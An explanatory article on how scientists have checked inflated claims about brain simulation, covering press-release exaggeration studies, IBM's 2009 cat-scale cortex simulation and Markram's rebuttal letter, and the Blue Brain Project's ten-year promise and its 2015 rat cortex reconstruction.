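# How scientists have checked inflated claims about brain simulation and AI

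## What counts as an inflated claim, and who checks it

An inflated claim is a public statement stronger than the evidence in the technical record behind it, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. The technical record is anything a specialist could examine, such as a paper, a data set, computer code or a test log. Brain simulation and artificial intelligence (AI) have produced a series of such claims since 2009, when IBM announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's cortex. Other scientists have exposed many of them, though the speed and effects of their work have varied widely.

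A single verb can inflate a claim. *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, Tangermann's article for the technology site Futurism, reported that a team at Germany's Jülich Research Centre had "demonstrated" that a network of simulated nerve cells could run on the JUPITER supercomputer, "effectively matching the cerebral cortex's 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections". The paper behind the article, *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025), describes no run on JUPITER. The largest network the group ran had 230.4 million neurons and used 1,024 graphics processors (GPUs) of Leonardo, an Italian supercomputer. The computing centre's rules didn't allow bigger jobs, so the group relied on estimates for larger networks. It had four processes on a single node each build their own share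 of a much larger network, without building the rest or simulating any activity, and recorded how much memory and time this took. It concluded from such dry runs and JUPITER's specifications that 20 billion neurons "can be reached".

That figure is about 87 times the largest network that ran. The match with the human cortex is also loose. By the paper's estimate, 35 trillion connections are roughly a tenth of the cortex's total, so 100 trillion would be less than a third. The simulated connections were also random, unlike those in any cortex. Tangermann did include a caution from Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex, who said that even with simulations the size of a brain, "we can't make simulations of the brain".

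Nobody committed fraud here. Golosio and colleagues label their results "simulated" or "estimated" throughout. Fraud involves deception, and US federal rules define research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, exempting honest error. In an honest error, the record itself is wrong, perhaps because of a software bug or a mislabelled sample, and the public statement may match that record. A failed forecast is one that events prove wrong. It was inflated only if the evidence available at the time did not justify the speaker's confidence, and an inflated forecast can still come true by luck. The categories overlap, since a fraudster also makes claims that the real evidence does not support. But a checker can identify an inflated claim without knowing the speaker's motives, by comparing the statement with the record as it stood on the day the statement was made.

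### The basic terms

A neuron is a nerve cell that gathers electrical signals from other cells and sends out a brief pulse, called a spike, when its voltage passes a threshold. A synapse is the junction through which one neuron acts on another. Synapses differ in strength, and learning changes them. Gawrylewski, in *The brain, solved*, puts the human brain at more than 86 billion neurons and about 100 trillion synapses. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has only about a quarter of those neurons, so a model with as many neurons as the cortex would still have far fewer than the whole brain.

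A point neuron is a simulated nerve cell reduced to a single point with a few equations, without branches or detailed chemistry. In a common version, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the voltage V obeys

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R·I

Here I is the incoming current, R the cell's electrical resistance, and τ the time the voltage takes to leak back towards its resting value, V_rest. When V reaches the threshold, the program records a spike, resets V and passes the spike on. More detailed "biophysical" models divide each cell into many compartments, each with its own equations.

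A connectome is a map of which neurons in a nervous system connect to which. The fruit fly's covers roughly 100,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a review of brain models, describes a brain-wide network of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons that Shiu and colleagues built from this map. The map does not give the electrical properties of each cell or the effect of the chemicals that spread through whole regions, so modellers have to assume or fit them.

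A simulation imitates some aspect of a system's behaviour by any means, while an emulation reproduces the behaviour by reproducing its internal causes. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* illustrates the difference with a program that imitates a person based on their diary. If someone asked it about a childhood memory that the diary omits, the program would most likely invent a plausible answer. An emulation would find the memory trace or report that there was none. The report also notes that researchers use "whole brain" inconsistently, and reserves the term for models with at least 90% of the target brain's neurons.

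### Five kinds of claim

Claims about size are the easiest to check because they need only a count of neurons and synapses in a run that took place, though the total depends on what one includes. *CerebroSim* (2026), a paper on a newer simulator, cites an earlier "Digital Brain" model with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs, so simulations with as many neurons as a human brain do exist. Golosio and colleagues, who credit the Digital Brain with up to 10 billion neurons, note that it does not store information about individual synapses. Later simulations are not always larger. In *Largest neuronal network simulation achieved using K computer* (2013), the Japanese research institute RIKEN and its partners, including Diesmann of Jülich, announced a simulation that, according to Science 2.0, had 1.73 billion neurons and needed 40 minutes to simulate one second of activity.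 It had over seven times as many neurons as the 2025 Leonardo run, in which Diesmann also took part. The Science 2.0 account said that the wiring was random and that the run was "not supposed to provide new insight into the brain".

Fidelity is how closely a model's internal workings match measurements from the real system, so only such measurements can support a claim about it. The mouse cortex model that the Allen Institute helped to build has 9 million neurons, which is few by the standards above, but they are biophysical. A match between a model's output and the brain's is weaker evidence, because a model can produce the right spikes for the wrong reasons. Frégnac (2021) notes in *How Blue is the Sky?* that different combinations of excitation and inhibition can give a neuron the same spikes. Golosio and colleagues checked their version of a macaque cortex model against an earlier version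 of the software. The agreement is good evidence that the new code computes the same model, but showing that the model resembles a real macaque cortex would require recordings from macaques.

A claim about function is a claim that a model does what the real system does, such as seeing, walking or solving a problem. Checking it requires a test of behaviour and a control experiment, which reruns the model with the supposed cause removed or replaced. If a simulated animal walks because of its connectome, it should walk worse with scrambled wiring. The "uploaded" fruit fly of 2026 raised this issue. Size alone does not establish function, though it may affect it. Diesmann told New Scientist that large networks can do "qualitatively different things" from small ones, which is a reason to build and test them.

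Forecasts cannot be true or false yet, so they have to be judged on indirect evidence: milestones already met, a stated path to the rest, and the record of similar predictions. That record is poor. Frégnac recalls that the founders of AI in the 1950s expected ten men to make significant advances in a two-month summer project. A current forecast comes from a new Stanford initiative, which aims to build a digital twin of the human brain, a model meant to mirror the real organ, from data that scientists plan to collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reported open questions about whether the twin would be useful or feasible.

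Safety claims (that something bad will not happen) are the hardest to support, because the evidence is only that nobody has found a failure, and its strength depends on how hard people looked. If a system passes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, so 300 clean trials are compatible with one failure in every hundred uses. This limit applies only if the trials resemble real use. If the system behaves differently when it is being tested, more trials of the same sort do not help.

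### Where exaggeration enters

Scientists tend to blame journalists for hype, and the best-known test of that belief comes from health research. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) gathered 462 press releases that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011 on health-related studies, along with the paper behind each release and 668 resulting news stories. They looked for advice to readers, causal claims drawn from correlations, and conclusions about humans drawn from research on animals, cells or simulations. They counted a release or story as exaggerated if it went further than the paper. In *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the study with 348 releases from 2014 and 2015,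 and this time two people coded every item.

| | Advice | Cause from correlation | Humans from non-human research |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sumner and colleagues, releases of 2011** | | | |
| Press releases that exaggerated | 40% | 33% | 36% |
| News that exaggerated, after an exaggerated release | 58% | 81% | 86% |
| News that exaggerated, after a release that did not | 17% | 18% | 10% |
| **Bratton and colleagues, releases of 2014–15** | | | |
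| Press releases that exaggerated | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| News that exaggerated, after an exaggerated release | 49% | 82% | 72% |
| News that exaggerated, after a release that did not | 60% | 16% | 9% |

Most of the inflation was already in the universities' press releases. In the second sample, the link between exaggeration in press releases and in news stories held up for causal claims and for conclusions about humans, but not for advice. Bratton and colleagues suspect this is because of how they defined exaggerated advice. Under their definition, a press officer who added a warning not to overindulge in chocolate would count as exaggerating if the paper didn't include that warning.

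Both studies are observational, and a bold finding might lead the press officer and the reporter to use bold language independently. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, therefore ran a randomised trial. They took 312 press releases from nine press offices and, for about half of them, chosen at random, suggested wording that fitted the strength of the evidence. News headlines matched the evidence in 56% of cases where they had intervened and 52% where they had not. The effect is small, partly because many releases in the comparison group were already cautious and because press offices could refuse the suggestions. Grouping the releases by their final wording gives a much wider gap, 60% against 32%, but that comparison is no longer randomised. The suggested wording did not reduce coverage, as 55% of releases in each group made the news.

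Later work suggests that attention to the problem reduces it but doesn't end it. In *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) found fewer causal overstatements after the 2014 study. In *Discordance in causal terminology between scientific papers and subsequent press releases*, Eagle and Sherry (2026) examined coverage of a brain disease associated with repeated blows to the head. They found stronger causal wording in 39 of 61 press releases than in the papers' abstracts. Their method is crude because it averages points for individual words, with two for "cause" and none for "associated". The largest gap in the sample comes from a release with only one scored word.

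Papers can also inflate their own findings, which is called *overinterpretation*. *Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology* reviews 62 studies and reports that the problem was common among them. None had an available protocol against which a reader could check the analysis. One abstract mentioned 29 models, but no main text reported more than six. Sumner and colleagues measured exaggeration against the published paper, so they probably underestimated the total. Their method also requires a paper, and companies sometimes announce products without one.

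### Promises and organised scepticism

The evidence that exaggeration does not increase news coverage is not unanimous: a Dutch study that Bratton and colleagues cite found exaggerated releases 1.5 times as likely to reach the news. But the sociology of expectations holds that the main reward for exaggeration is money and allies. *The role of expectations, hype and ethics in neuroimaging and neuromodulation futures* (Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen, 2014) summarises the field's findings: a vision of the future gives researchers a common goal, attracts collaborators and justifies public spending, and so can help bring that future about. Kennedy promised a moon landing in 1961, before the technology existed, and the promise was kept. When a promise fails, people are disappointed and call it hype. Investors lose money, trust in the field suffers, and more achievable projects have meanwhile gone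 without funding. Frégnac writes of an "economy of promises" in brain simulation. In such an economy, funders often pay years before anyone can check the results, which favours the bolder of two applicants. The press-release studies did not measure grants or investment, so they neither confirm nor refute this.

The norm of organised scepticism opposes that incentive. As the American sociologist Robert K. Merton described it in 1942, scientists should withhold judgement until the evidence is in, and examine every claim by the same empirical and logical standards, whoever makes it. The scepticism is organised in that it belongs to institutions and does not depend on anyone being suspicious by temperament. It took nine forms in the cases that follow.

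| Check | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review: specialists read a paper before publication | Weak methods, and conclusions that outrun the paper's data | Well-faked data, or what the authors later tell the press |
| Prizes | Merit by the prize's own criteria, such as computing speed | Whether the work supports claims outside those criteria |
| Criticism by rivals | Technical flaws that few others would notice | Flaws in material the rivals have not seen |
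| Open letters and boycotts | A wide loss of confidence among specialists | Which particular claims are false |
| Commissioned reviews: the funder or project appoints the experts | Missed goals and poor management, from internal documents | Problems outside the terms the funder sets |
| Replication: others repeat the work | Results that came from chance, error or an unreported step | A flaw in the design that the repeat shares |
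| Control experiments | Whether the supposed cause produces the result | Whether the result holds outside the experiment |
| Journalism | Contradictions between statements, documents and witnesses | Technical faults that no source explains to the reporter |
| Outside testing: independent people try the system on their own tasks | Performance that drops on unfamiliar tasks | Failures that the chosen tasks do not provoke |

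Peer review is the most prestigious of the nine checks but covers the least, because referees see the paper and not the press release, the talk or the interview. Replication, control experiments and outside testing come closest to settling a dispute, but unlike criticism and open letters, they require someone to release the code, the data or the system.

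## IBM's cat-scale brain simulation, 2009

In November 2009, at a supercomputing conference in Portland, Oregon, IBM announced a simulation with more neurons and synapses than a cat's cortex. Dharmendra Modha, IBM's manager of brain-inspired computing research, led the team. The US defence research agency DARPA supported the work through SyNAPSE, a programme to develop electronics inspired by the brain's design. The day after the announcement, Ananthanarayanan, Esser, Simon and Modha won a Gordon Bell Prize, one of the top awards in supercomputing, for their paper on the simulation, *The Cat is Out of the Bag*. A few days later, Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who led the rival Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, called the announcement a scam.

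Markram was right that the simulation was nothing like a cat's brain, but Modha had said so himself. The team's claim about size was sound. Its claim about speed went beyond the evidence, but Markram didn't mention that claim in his letter.

### What C2 simulated

The team's simulator, C2, divides time into small steps. *FAQs and Summary* (Modha, 2007) describes how it worked in an earlier simulation on the scale of a rat's cortex. At each step C2 updates every neuron, and if a neuron fires, C2 sends a message to each cell it connects to. It updates a synapse only when the cell on either side fires. This matters because synapses outnumber neurons by thousands to one and account for most of the memory, calculation and messages. If each cell fires once a second, each synapse needs two updates a second. Updating each synapse at every 0.1-millisecond step of the 2009 runs would take 10,000 updates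 a second per synapse.

The team ran C2 on Dawn, an IBM Blue Gene/P supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory with 147,456 processors and 144 terabytes of memory. One model had 1.6 billion neurons and 8.87 trillion synapses, and much of its wiring followed statistics from a study of cat cortex. Another had 0.9 billion neurons and 9 trillion synapses, with simpler random wiring. In its announcement, IBM rounded the figures to 1 billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses, which overstated the number of synapses in either model by more than 10%.

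All the cells were point neurons, but more complex than the simplest kind because they could adapt their firing rate. The synapses followed a learning rule called spike-timing-dependent plasticity, which strengthens a synapse when the sending cell fires just before the receiving one and weakens it when the order is reversed.

IBM also described the work as 4.5% of a human cortex, which it put at about 20 billion neurons and 200 trillion synapses. The model with 0.9 billion neurons had 4.5% of each. The model with 1.6 billion neurons would be 8% of a human cortex by neurons but only 4.4% by synapses, so IBM's figure was conservative. That figure applies only to the cortex, and the two models had between 1% and 2% as many neurons as a whole human brain.

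Memory set the limit on size, and a simple division shows how little the program could record about each synapse:

144 trillion bytes ÷ 8.87 trillion synapses ≈ 16 bytes per synapse

Counting a terabyte in binary units, as computer engineers often do, raises this figure to nearly 18 bytes per synapse. Modha had also budgeted 16 bytes per synapse for the rat-scale model in 2007. Sixteen bytes hold four 32-bit numbers. Identifying one neuron among 1.6 billion takes 31 bits, so one of the four numbers could identify the receiving neuron. The others could hold the strength of the synapse, the delay before a signal arrives, and the time of the last spike, which the learning rule needs. That leaves no room for the synapse's shape, its position on a branch or its supply of chemical transmitter. Sixteen bytes is also an upper limit, because the neurons and the messages between processors need memory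 too. The budget has not grown much since. In the 2025 runs on the Leonardo supercomputer, Golosio and colleagues put 2.53 billion synapses on each 64-gigabyte graphics processor, or about 25 bytes per synapse.

IBM's paper used an estimate of 763 million neurons and 6.1 trillion synapses for a cat's cortex. In 2017 Jardim-Messeder, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues published a direct count of about 250 million neurons, made by dissolving brain tissue and counting the cell nuclei. By that count, IBM's larger model had more than six times as many neurons as a real cat's cortex, so it exceeded the cortex by a wider margin than IBM's estimate implied.

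### "Near real-time"

The announcement's claim about speed was much weaker. In *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner*, a press release for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, IBM's partner in the project, Vu (2009) called the work "the first near real-time cortical simulation" of its size. But on the day of the announcement, Modha (2009) wrote in *Archives for 2009* that the simulation ran 100 to 1,000 times slower than real time, so one second of brain activity took about 2 to 17 minutes to simulate. Later in the same post he gave a slightly better figure of 1/83 of real time, or 83 seconds of computing for every second simulated.

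Modha had used the phrase "near real-time" in 2007 for the rat-scale model. It was already generous then, since the model took nine seconds to simulate one second if the cells fired once a second on average. By 2009 the models were much larger, the time steps were ten times finer, and the slowdown had grown by a factor of ten to a hundred, but the label stayed the same. The claim was inflated, and anyone could have caught it by reading Modha's post.

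Vu also presented the result as progress towards a computer that "simulates and emulates the brain's abilities for sensation, perception, action, interaction and cognition". The simulation tested none of those abilities. Modha wrote that the simulated cat "does not chase the rat", and that neuroscientists could not yet explain how to wire up a system that thinks. The team had released a film in which a stimulus shaped like the IBM logo spread through the network, and he warned viewers that the network was not learning the logo.

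He did claim some fidelity, writing that activity travelled through the model in a pattern "remarkably similar" to that in experiments on real brains, and that the model alternated between active and quiet periods, as brains do in sleep. The post gives no measure of how similar the patterns were, and even a close match would be weak evidence that the model worked like a brain.

Reporters dropped most of the caveats. CRN's *IBM Simulates A Cat's Brain* (2009) repeated "near real-time". Discover said the simulation "packs more brainpower than a cat" and credited it to BlueMatter, a separate program for mapping the wiring of the human brain from scans. Despite its headline, The Register's *IBM lab builds computerized cat brain* (2009) reported the slowdown of 100 to 1,000 times. The error about the cat persisted in 2011, when Scientific American's *IBM Simulates 4.5 percent of the Human Brain*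 stated that IBM had managed to "completely simulate" the brains of a mouse, a rat and a cat. It also gave IBM's numbers for the human cortex as totals for the whole brain.

The institutions were responsible for the "near real-time" claim. Headline writers were mostly responsible for the claim that IBM had simulated a cat's brain, though IBM made that exaggeration easy by naming its model after an animal.

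### Markram's letter

Markram wrote a letter to Bernard Meyerson, a senior IBM executive, and shared it with journalists. jbenet (2012) later posted a copy on the code-sharing site GitHub. Markram begins by calling IBM's report "no where near a cat-scale brain simulation" and then lists six objections.

Markram's strongest objection was that IBM's cells were point neurons, with no branches, no detailed ion channels (the pores that carry electrical current into and out of a cell) and "totally trivial synapses", so the model left out 99.999% of the brain. He was right about the branches, which matter because real neurons receive thousands of inputs at different places on them, and the position of an input affects what it does. But he gave no basis for his percentage, and his description of the synapses was unfair, because IBM's C2 simulator modelled four types of synaptic channel whose behaviour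 varied with time and voltage. IBM had also been open about the simplification. Modha's post described the cells as "single-compartment, phenomenological neurons", which is a technical term for the same thing.

Markram also said that such simulations were trivial and had been around for decades. His own group had run tens of millions of point neurons four years earlier, just to test its equipment. He was partly right. IBM had simulated 512 neurons in 1956, and its 2009 models were not the largest ever run. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich had already simulated a simple model the size of a human brain, with 100 billion neurons and a thousand trillion synapses. According to a description at acamedia.info, one second of activity took 50 days on a cluster of 27 processors, and the synapses could not learn. IBM's models were far smaller, but their synapses could learn and they ran in minutes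 rather than weeks. This was a real advance in computing, though researchers learned little about cats from it.

Markram had a weaker case when he denied that C2 was an innovation in simulation technology. He wrote that most existing simulators, including NEST, could do the same, and that his group could do it "this very second" by loading a network onto such a machine. For *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009), IEEE Spectrum asked Ben Chandler, a doctoral student at Boston University, about this claim. Chandler doubted that other simulators could handle 147,000 processors or 144 terabytes of memory, and was impressed that the workload varied by only 0.3% between processor cores. His university was working for IBM's competitors in the SyNAPSE programme, so he had no obvious reason to flatter IBM, though his group had an interest in the programme's reputation.

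Later events supported Chandler. As a network spreads over more processors, each processor has to store information about more cells elsewhere in the network that might send it a spike, and this information can fill the memory before the synapses do. NEST's developers had to redesign how it stored connections. Their run with RIKEN on the K computer, which simulated slightly more neurons than IBM's, did not take place until 2013.

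Markram's fourth objection was that the model was "light years away from a cat brain" and simpler than an ant's, and that IBM was misleading the public. Markram was right about function and could have gone further, since IEEE Spectrum noted that nobody had yet simulated even a fruit fly reacting to a drink of sugar water. It is harder to judge whether IBM misled people. Modha corrected journalists who said "cat brain", telling them that it was a "cat-SCALE simulation", and "scale" was accurate if it meant the number of neurons and synapses. Markram's opening line was wrong by that measure. But IBM chose a word that few readers would take as narrowly as its engineers did, which made the headlines predictable.

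Markram added that no qualified neuroscientist would agree that this was close to a cat's brain. He didn't name any neuroscientists, but he was probably right, and Modha would presumably have agreed. Markram also accused Modha of having earlier claimed to simulate a mouse's brain. Modha had answered "No" to the question "Is it a Rat Brain?" in his 2007 account of the rat-scale model.

Markram's last objection was to the term "reverse engineering", which means working out how a thing was made by taking it apart. He said that IBM's models had nothing to do with it, and that IBM had borrowed the idea, along with the progression from mouse to human, to "ride on Blue Brain". Modha's post uses the term for the ultimate goal of the research, to "engineer the mind by reverse engineering the brain". The term is unobjectionable as a goal, but it would have been an inflated description of the 2009 models,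 because they used the average wiring of a piece of cortex and did not explain what the wiring was for. The charge of borrowing is about motive, and the letter contains no evidence for it.

Markram also found it "beyond belief" that anyone would award a Gordon Bell Prize for this work. He misunderstood the prize, which rewards achievements in high-performance computing, not a model's resemblance to an animal. Vu reported that the team won in the special category, for innovative techniques that produced new levels of performance on a real application. IEEE Spectrum also explained that the prize was for computing, in reply to people who wanted it revoked. The award was therefore good evidence that C2 was an impressive program, but not that it resembled a brain. Press coverage that put the prize next to the word "cat" made the two claims easy to confuse.

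Markram was a rival of Modha's. His Blue Brain project competed with Modha's team for attention and ran on its own IBM Blue Gene, and earlier that year he had promised to build a human brain within ten years. The rivalry doesn't make his technical points wrong, and it left him well placed to notice in days what general reporters had missed. But it may have shaped what he looked for. He promoted Blue Brain for its biological detail and judged IBM's project by the same standard, although Modha's team was mainly trying to design a computer chip. His six objections were about realism, novelty and motive. He didn't object to the description of the simulation as "near real-time", although it ran hundreds of times slower than real time.

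### After the letter

IBM retracted nothing, and the prize stands. Modha (2010), in *IBM's Pat Goldberg Memorial Best Paper Award*, announced that the paper also won one of IBM's own best-paper awards in July 2010. IBM did not release C2 or its source code, so other groups could not repeat the runs, and no outsider had examined the simulator by the time the dispute ended.

By 2012 the team had moved on to simulating its chip design, TrueNorth. *SC2012 Compass* (2012) describes the new simulator, which reproduces the functions of the chip's cores one for one. Modha (2012) reported a run with 65 billion neurons and 16 trillion synapses, 388 times slower than real time. The team then used 96 racks of the Sequoia supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore to simulate 530 billion neurons and 137 trillion synapses, about 1,500 times slower than real time. That is six times as many neurons as a human brain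 has, but each had only about 260 synapses, compared with 5,500 or more in the 2009 models. This time the team stated plainly that it had not built a biologically realistic simulation of a human brain, and that its neurons and synapses were abstractions for engineering purposes.

Markram's letter may have encouraged that disclaimer, but Modha had been writing similar ones since 2007. The 2009 work was partly right about future hardware. Modha had described the cat-scale model as equivalent to 1,000 future chips, each with a million neurons and 10 billion synapses. IBM's TrueNorth chip, unveiled in 2014, had a million neurons but only 256 million synapses.

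### The forecast for 2019

Modha's 2009 post also contained a forecast. In 2019, he wrote, a near real-time simulation on the scale of the human cortex "may become possible" on a computer with 4 petabytes of memory and a speed of one exaflop/s, or a billion billion calculations a second. The requirements follow from the runs on Dawn, which had a speed of about 0.5 petaflop/s (an exaflop is 1,000 petaflops) and handled 4.5% of a human cortex at 1/83 of real time:

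0.5 petaflop/s × 83 ÷ 0.045 ≈ 920 petaflop/s

144 terabytes ÷ 0.045 = 3,200 terabytes, or 3.2 petabytes

He estimated the date by extending the trend in the speed of the world's leading supercomputers by ten years. This was a better forecast than most in the field because he named the machine and gave his reasoning. He also assumed that the computing power needed would grow only in proportion to the size of the network, and that the hardware trend would hold.

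The trend slowed, and no computer reached an exaflop/s on the official Top500 ranking until Frontier, in the United States, did so in 2022. Large simulations followed, but each had to be limited in some other way to reach its size or level of detail.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Main simplification or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2 on Dawn, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.87 trillion | Point neurons |
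| Compass on Sequoia, 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | Neurons of a chip design, with few synapses each |
| Digital Brain, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | No stored record of individual synapses |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Detailed neurons, but far fewer of them |
| Random network on Leonardo, 2025 | 230 million | 2.59 trillion | Point neurons; estimates only for JUPITER |
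| CerebroSim on LineShine, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Point neurons; synapses that cannot learn |

JUPITER is the kind of exascale machine Modha had in mind, but its cortex-sized network is still only an estimate. Japan's Fugaku falls short of an exaflop/s on the standard test but is about a thousand times as fast as Dawn. Its mouse cortex simulation shows how much computing power it takes to meet Markram's first objection. Neuroscience News' *Supercomputer Builds Most Detailed Mouse Cortex Simulation* describes a model that includes the branches of each neuron. That level of detail required most of Fugaku's nodes, even though the network had fewer than a hundredth as many neurons as IBM had simulated in 2009.

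The closest match to the forecast is *CerebroSim*, which Feng and colleagues ran on the Chinese supercomputer LineShine in 2026, seven years after IBM's date. The run used 18,432 nodes with a peak speed of about 2.2 exaflop/s and more than 10 petabytes of memory, over twice what Modha thought necessary. The model covers the whole brain, with 16 billion neurons in the cortex, but its 100 trillion synapses are half the number IBM had assumed for the cortex alone. The team measured calculations per second and how efficiently the program ran on more nodes, but neither measure establishes that it runs in near real time.

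One of *CerebroSim*'s methods for saving memory also shows how misleading a synapse count can be. The program can store a short recipe for a group of connections and regenerate the individual synapses whenever a neuron fires. In a test on a small part of the brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 21.8% of the original. The method works only if synapses never change, because any change would be lost the next time the program regenerated them. Feng and colleagues left learning out of the model because, they say, biologists do not yet know enough to set its parameters across a whole brain. They also acknowledge an apparent mismatch between the output of such simulations and the signals that brain scanners record.

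## The Blue Brain Project's promise of a human brain in ten years

Four months before IBM announced its cat-scale simulation, Henry Markram gave a talk at the TEDGlobal conference in Oxford, *A brain in a supercomputer* (2009). He said that his mission was to build "a detailed, realistic computer model of the human brain". He ended by saying "We can do it within 10 years", and added that if the team succeeded, it would send a hologram to TED to talk to the audience.

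Markram was speaking for the Blue Brain Project, which he had founded in 2005 at EPFL, the Swiss federal technical university in Lausanne. The team planned to measure the shapes of real neurons, their ion channels and the statistics of how they connect, then rebuild cortical tissue cell by cell. The film-maker Noah Hutton followed the project for ten years. According to his film *In Silico* (2021), the team meant to start with a neocortical column, a cylinder of about 10,000 neurons that some scientists regard as the cortex's repeating unit. It would then move on to a whole mouse brain, a monkey's and finally a human's.

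Markram's own figures show that the promise was inflated on the day he made it. In 2009 the project had a simulation of one rodent column. He told the audience that the human neocortex has about a million columns, so the simulation had to grow a millionfold in ten years, doubling every six months. He also said that each neuron needed the computing power of a laptop, so the cortex alone would need the power of 10 billion laptops. IBM assumed in a forecast that year that the leading supercomputers would become roughly a thousand times faster by 2019. Markram needed another factor of a thousand, perhaps from a much bigger machine or simpler model cells, but he did not say where it would come from. He also did not explain how his team would get measurements from human brains to match those it had from rodents.

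Markram had not made the promise conditional on money either. Years later Eilif Muller, who ran many of the project's simulations, recalled Markram saying that ten years would be enough if he had the funds. Hutton replied that he didn't remember Markram mentioning money in the talk, and the transcript doesn't mention it. *mind over matter*, Boston University's report on a 2006 event in Boston where Markram described the project, includes a much more cautious remark: "It may not be completed in our lifetime".

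Markram also said in the talk that patterns of electrical activity in the simulated column were already "holding all the information about whatever stimulated it". To support that, someone would have to give the column several stimuli and work out from its activity which one it had received each time. He described no such test, and had just said that the team had not trained the column to represent anything in particular.

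### The reconstruction of 2015

Lehrer had written even earlier, in the press article *Out of the Blue* (2008), that the sceptics "for the most part, have been proven wrong", because the project had needed less than two years to simulate a column accurately. Terry Sejnowski of the Salk Institute, one of those sceptics, had called Blue Brain "bound to fail". But the project did not publish its full reconstruction until seven years after Lehrer's article, in *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015), which appeared in *Cell*.

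The paper describes a model of 0.29 cubic millimetres of the cortex of a two-week-old rat, from the area that receives sensation from the hind limb. The model has about 31,000 neurons, joined by 8 million connections with 37 million synapses. A human brain has about 2.8 million times as many neurons. IBM's 2009 model, which Markram had dismissed as trivial, had about 50,000 times as many neurons as his, though IBM's were only point neurons.

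To build the model, the team recorded from more than 14,000 neurons in slices of rat brain. Of these, 2,052 had taken up enough stain for experts to sort them by shape, and the team traced 1,009 in three dimensions. Slicing cuts off branches, so the team used software to repair the traced cells and then make copies with slightly different branch angles and lengths. The team sorted the cells into 55 types by shape, and 207 by shape and electrical behaviour, and placed model cells of each type at the measured densities.

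The wiring was mostly inferred. Once the model's cells were in place, their branches came close enough to form a synapse at 638 million points, far more than in real tissue. An algorithm removed about 94% of these contacts, using rules about how many synapses a connection usually has and how closely they are spaced along a branch. The result was a plausible wiring diagram for a piece of rat cortex, but not a connectome, because nobody had traced which cell connects to which in a real animal.

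Markram and colleagues then compared the model with measurements they had not used to build it. In one test, they used slices of rat cortex stained for seven chemical markers of inhibitory neurons. They assigned the same markers to the model's cells, using separate data on which cell types carry them, and compared the number of marked cells at each depth. The counts had a correlation of 0.65, so the model accounted for about 42% of the variation. They considered this reasonable given the noise in the biological data, but noted that they had used only a few of the known markers and called the model a "first draft". They also report that the model matched the number and position of synapses in every type of connection that experimenters had studied, but many of the model's 1,941 types had not yet been studied.

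The paper's largest claim is that the simulations reproduced a range of experiments, in brain slices and in living animals, "without parameter tuning". That matters because a modeller who adjusts a model until it matches an experiment has not predicted the result. The group also found that the simulated cells could switch sharply between firing together and firing independently.

Other neuroscientists disagreed about how much the paper had achieved. Hutton's film quotes remarks from the New York Times in which Cori Bargmann called it a tour de force but said such simulations were in their infancy. Zach Mainen said nothing in it was striking "except that it was a lot of work". Moritz Helmstaedter of the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research said, in a comment that ZME Science reprinted, "There are no real findings". Markram, with four years left of the ten in his promise, told Scientific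 American that a human simulation would need a billion times more calculation than this one.

### How to tell whether a simulated brain is right

Sebastian Seung, then at MIT, asked Hutton how anyone would have known that the activity on the project's screens was wrong if it had looked different. This is hard to answer because very different brains can behave alike. The review *Pareto optimality, economy–effectiveness trade-offs and ion channel degeneracy* explains that many combinations of ion-channel settings produce similar activity, both in single cells and in whole circuits, which biologists call degeneracy. A model that matches a recording therefore may not have the right parts. Jirsa (2021), in *Say What Was Not Said*, identifies degeneracy as the root of many objections to Blue Brain.

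The problem is worse when very different models can produce the same output. The project's staff were encouraged when waves of activity spread through the simulated tissue while only a few cells fired at a time, as happens in living brains. But Frégnac points out that earlier large models had shown the same behaviour whatever their level of biological detail, so the waves are not evidence that the detail is correct or that a model needs it.

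Eve Marder of Brandeis University, whose laboratory had measured how much the same neuron varies from one animal to the next, had other objections. *Charismatic and Visionary Leaders* (Marder, 2021) traces them to a talk Markram gave in Barcelona in 2012. A column in a living brain constantly exchanges signals with other regions, so it is unclear what an isolated column should do. Neurons in a slice almost certainly behave differently from neurons in an intact brain. She also thought it "magical thinking" to expect a model to work automatically because its parts were realistic, when nobody had defined what working meant.

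Her remaining objection was to averaging. Suppose a cell fires properly only if the strengths of two of its channels multiply to 4. Cells with strengths of 1 and 4, or 4 and 1, both work. Their average has strengths of 2.5 and 2.5, which multiply to 6.25, so it doesn't fire properly. Real cells have many more channels, and the Blue Brain team combined measurements from many animals. Bernard (2021), in *The Beauty and the Beast*, summarizes Marder and Jirsa's view that the chance of building a working brain from measurements of different animals would be close to zero. The 2015 model partly addressed this objection, since it kept the varied shapes of individual cells and included separate versions based on the dimensions of five animals. But no cell in it had all its properties measured together with those of its neighbours in one brain.

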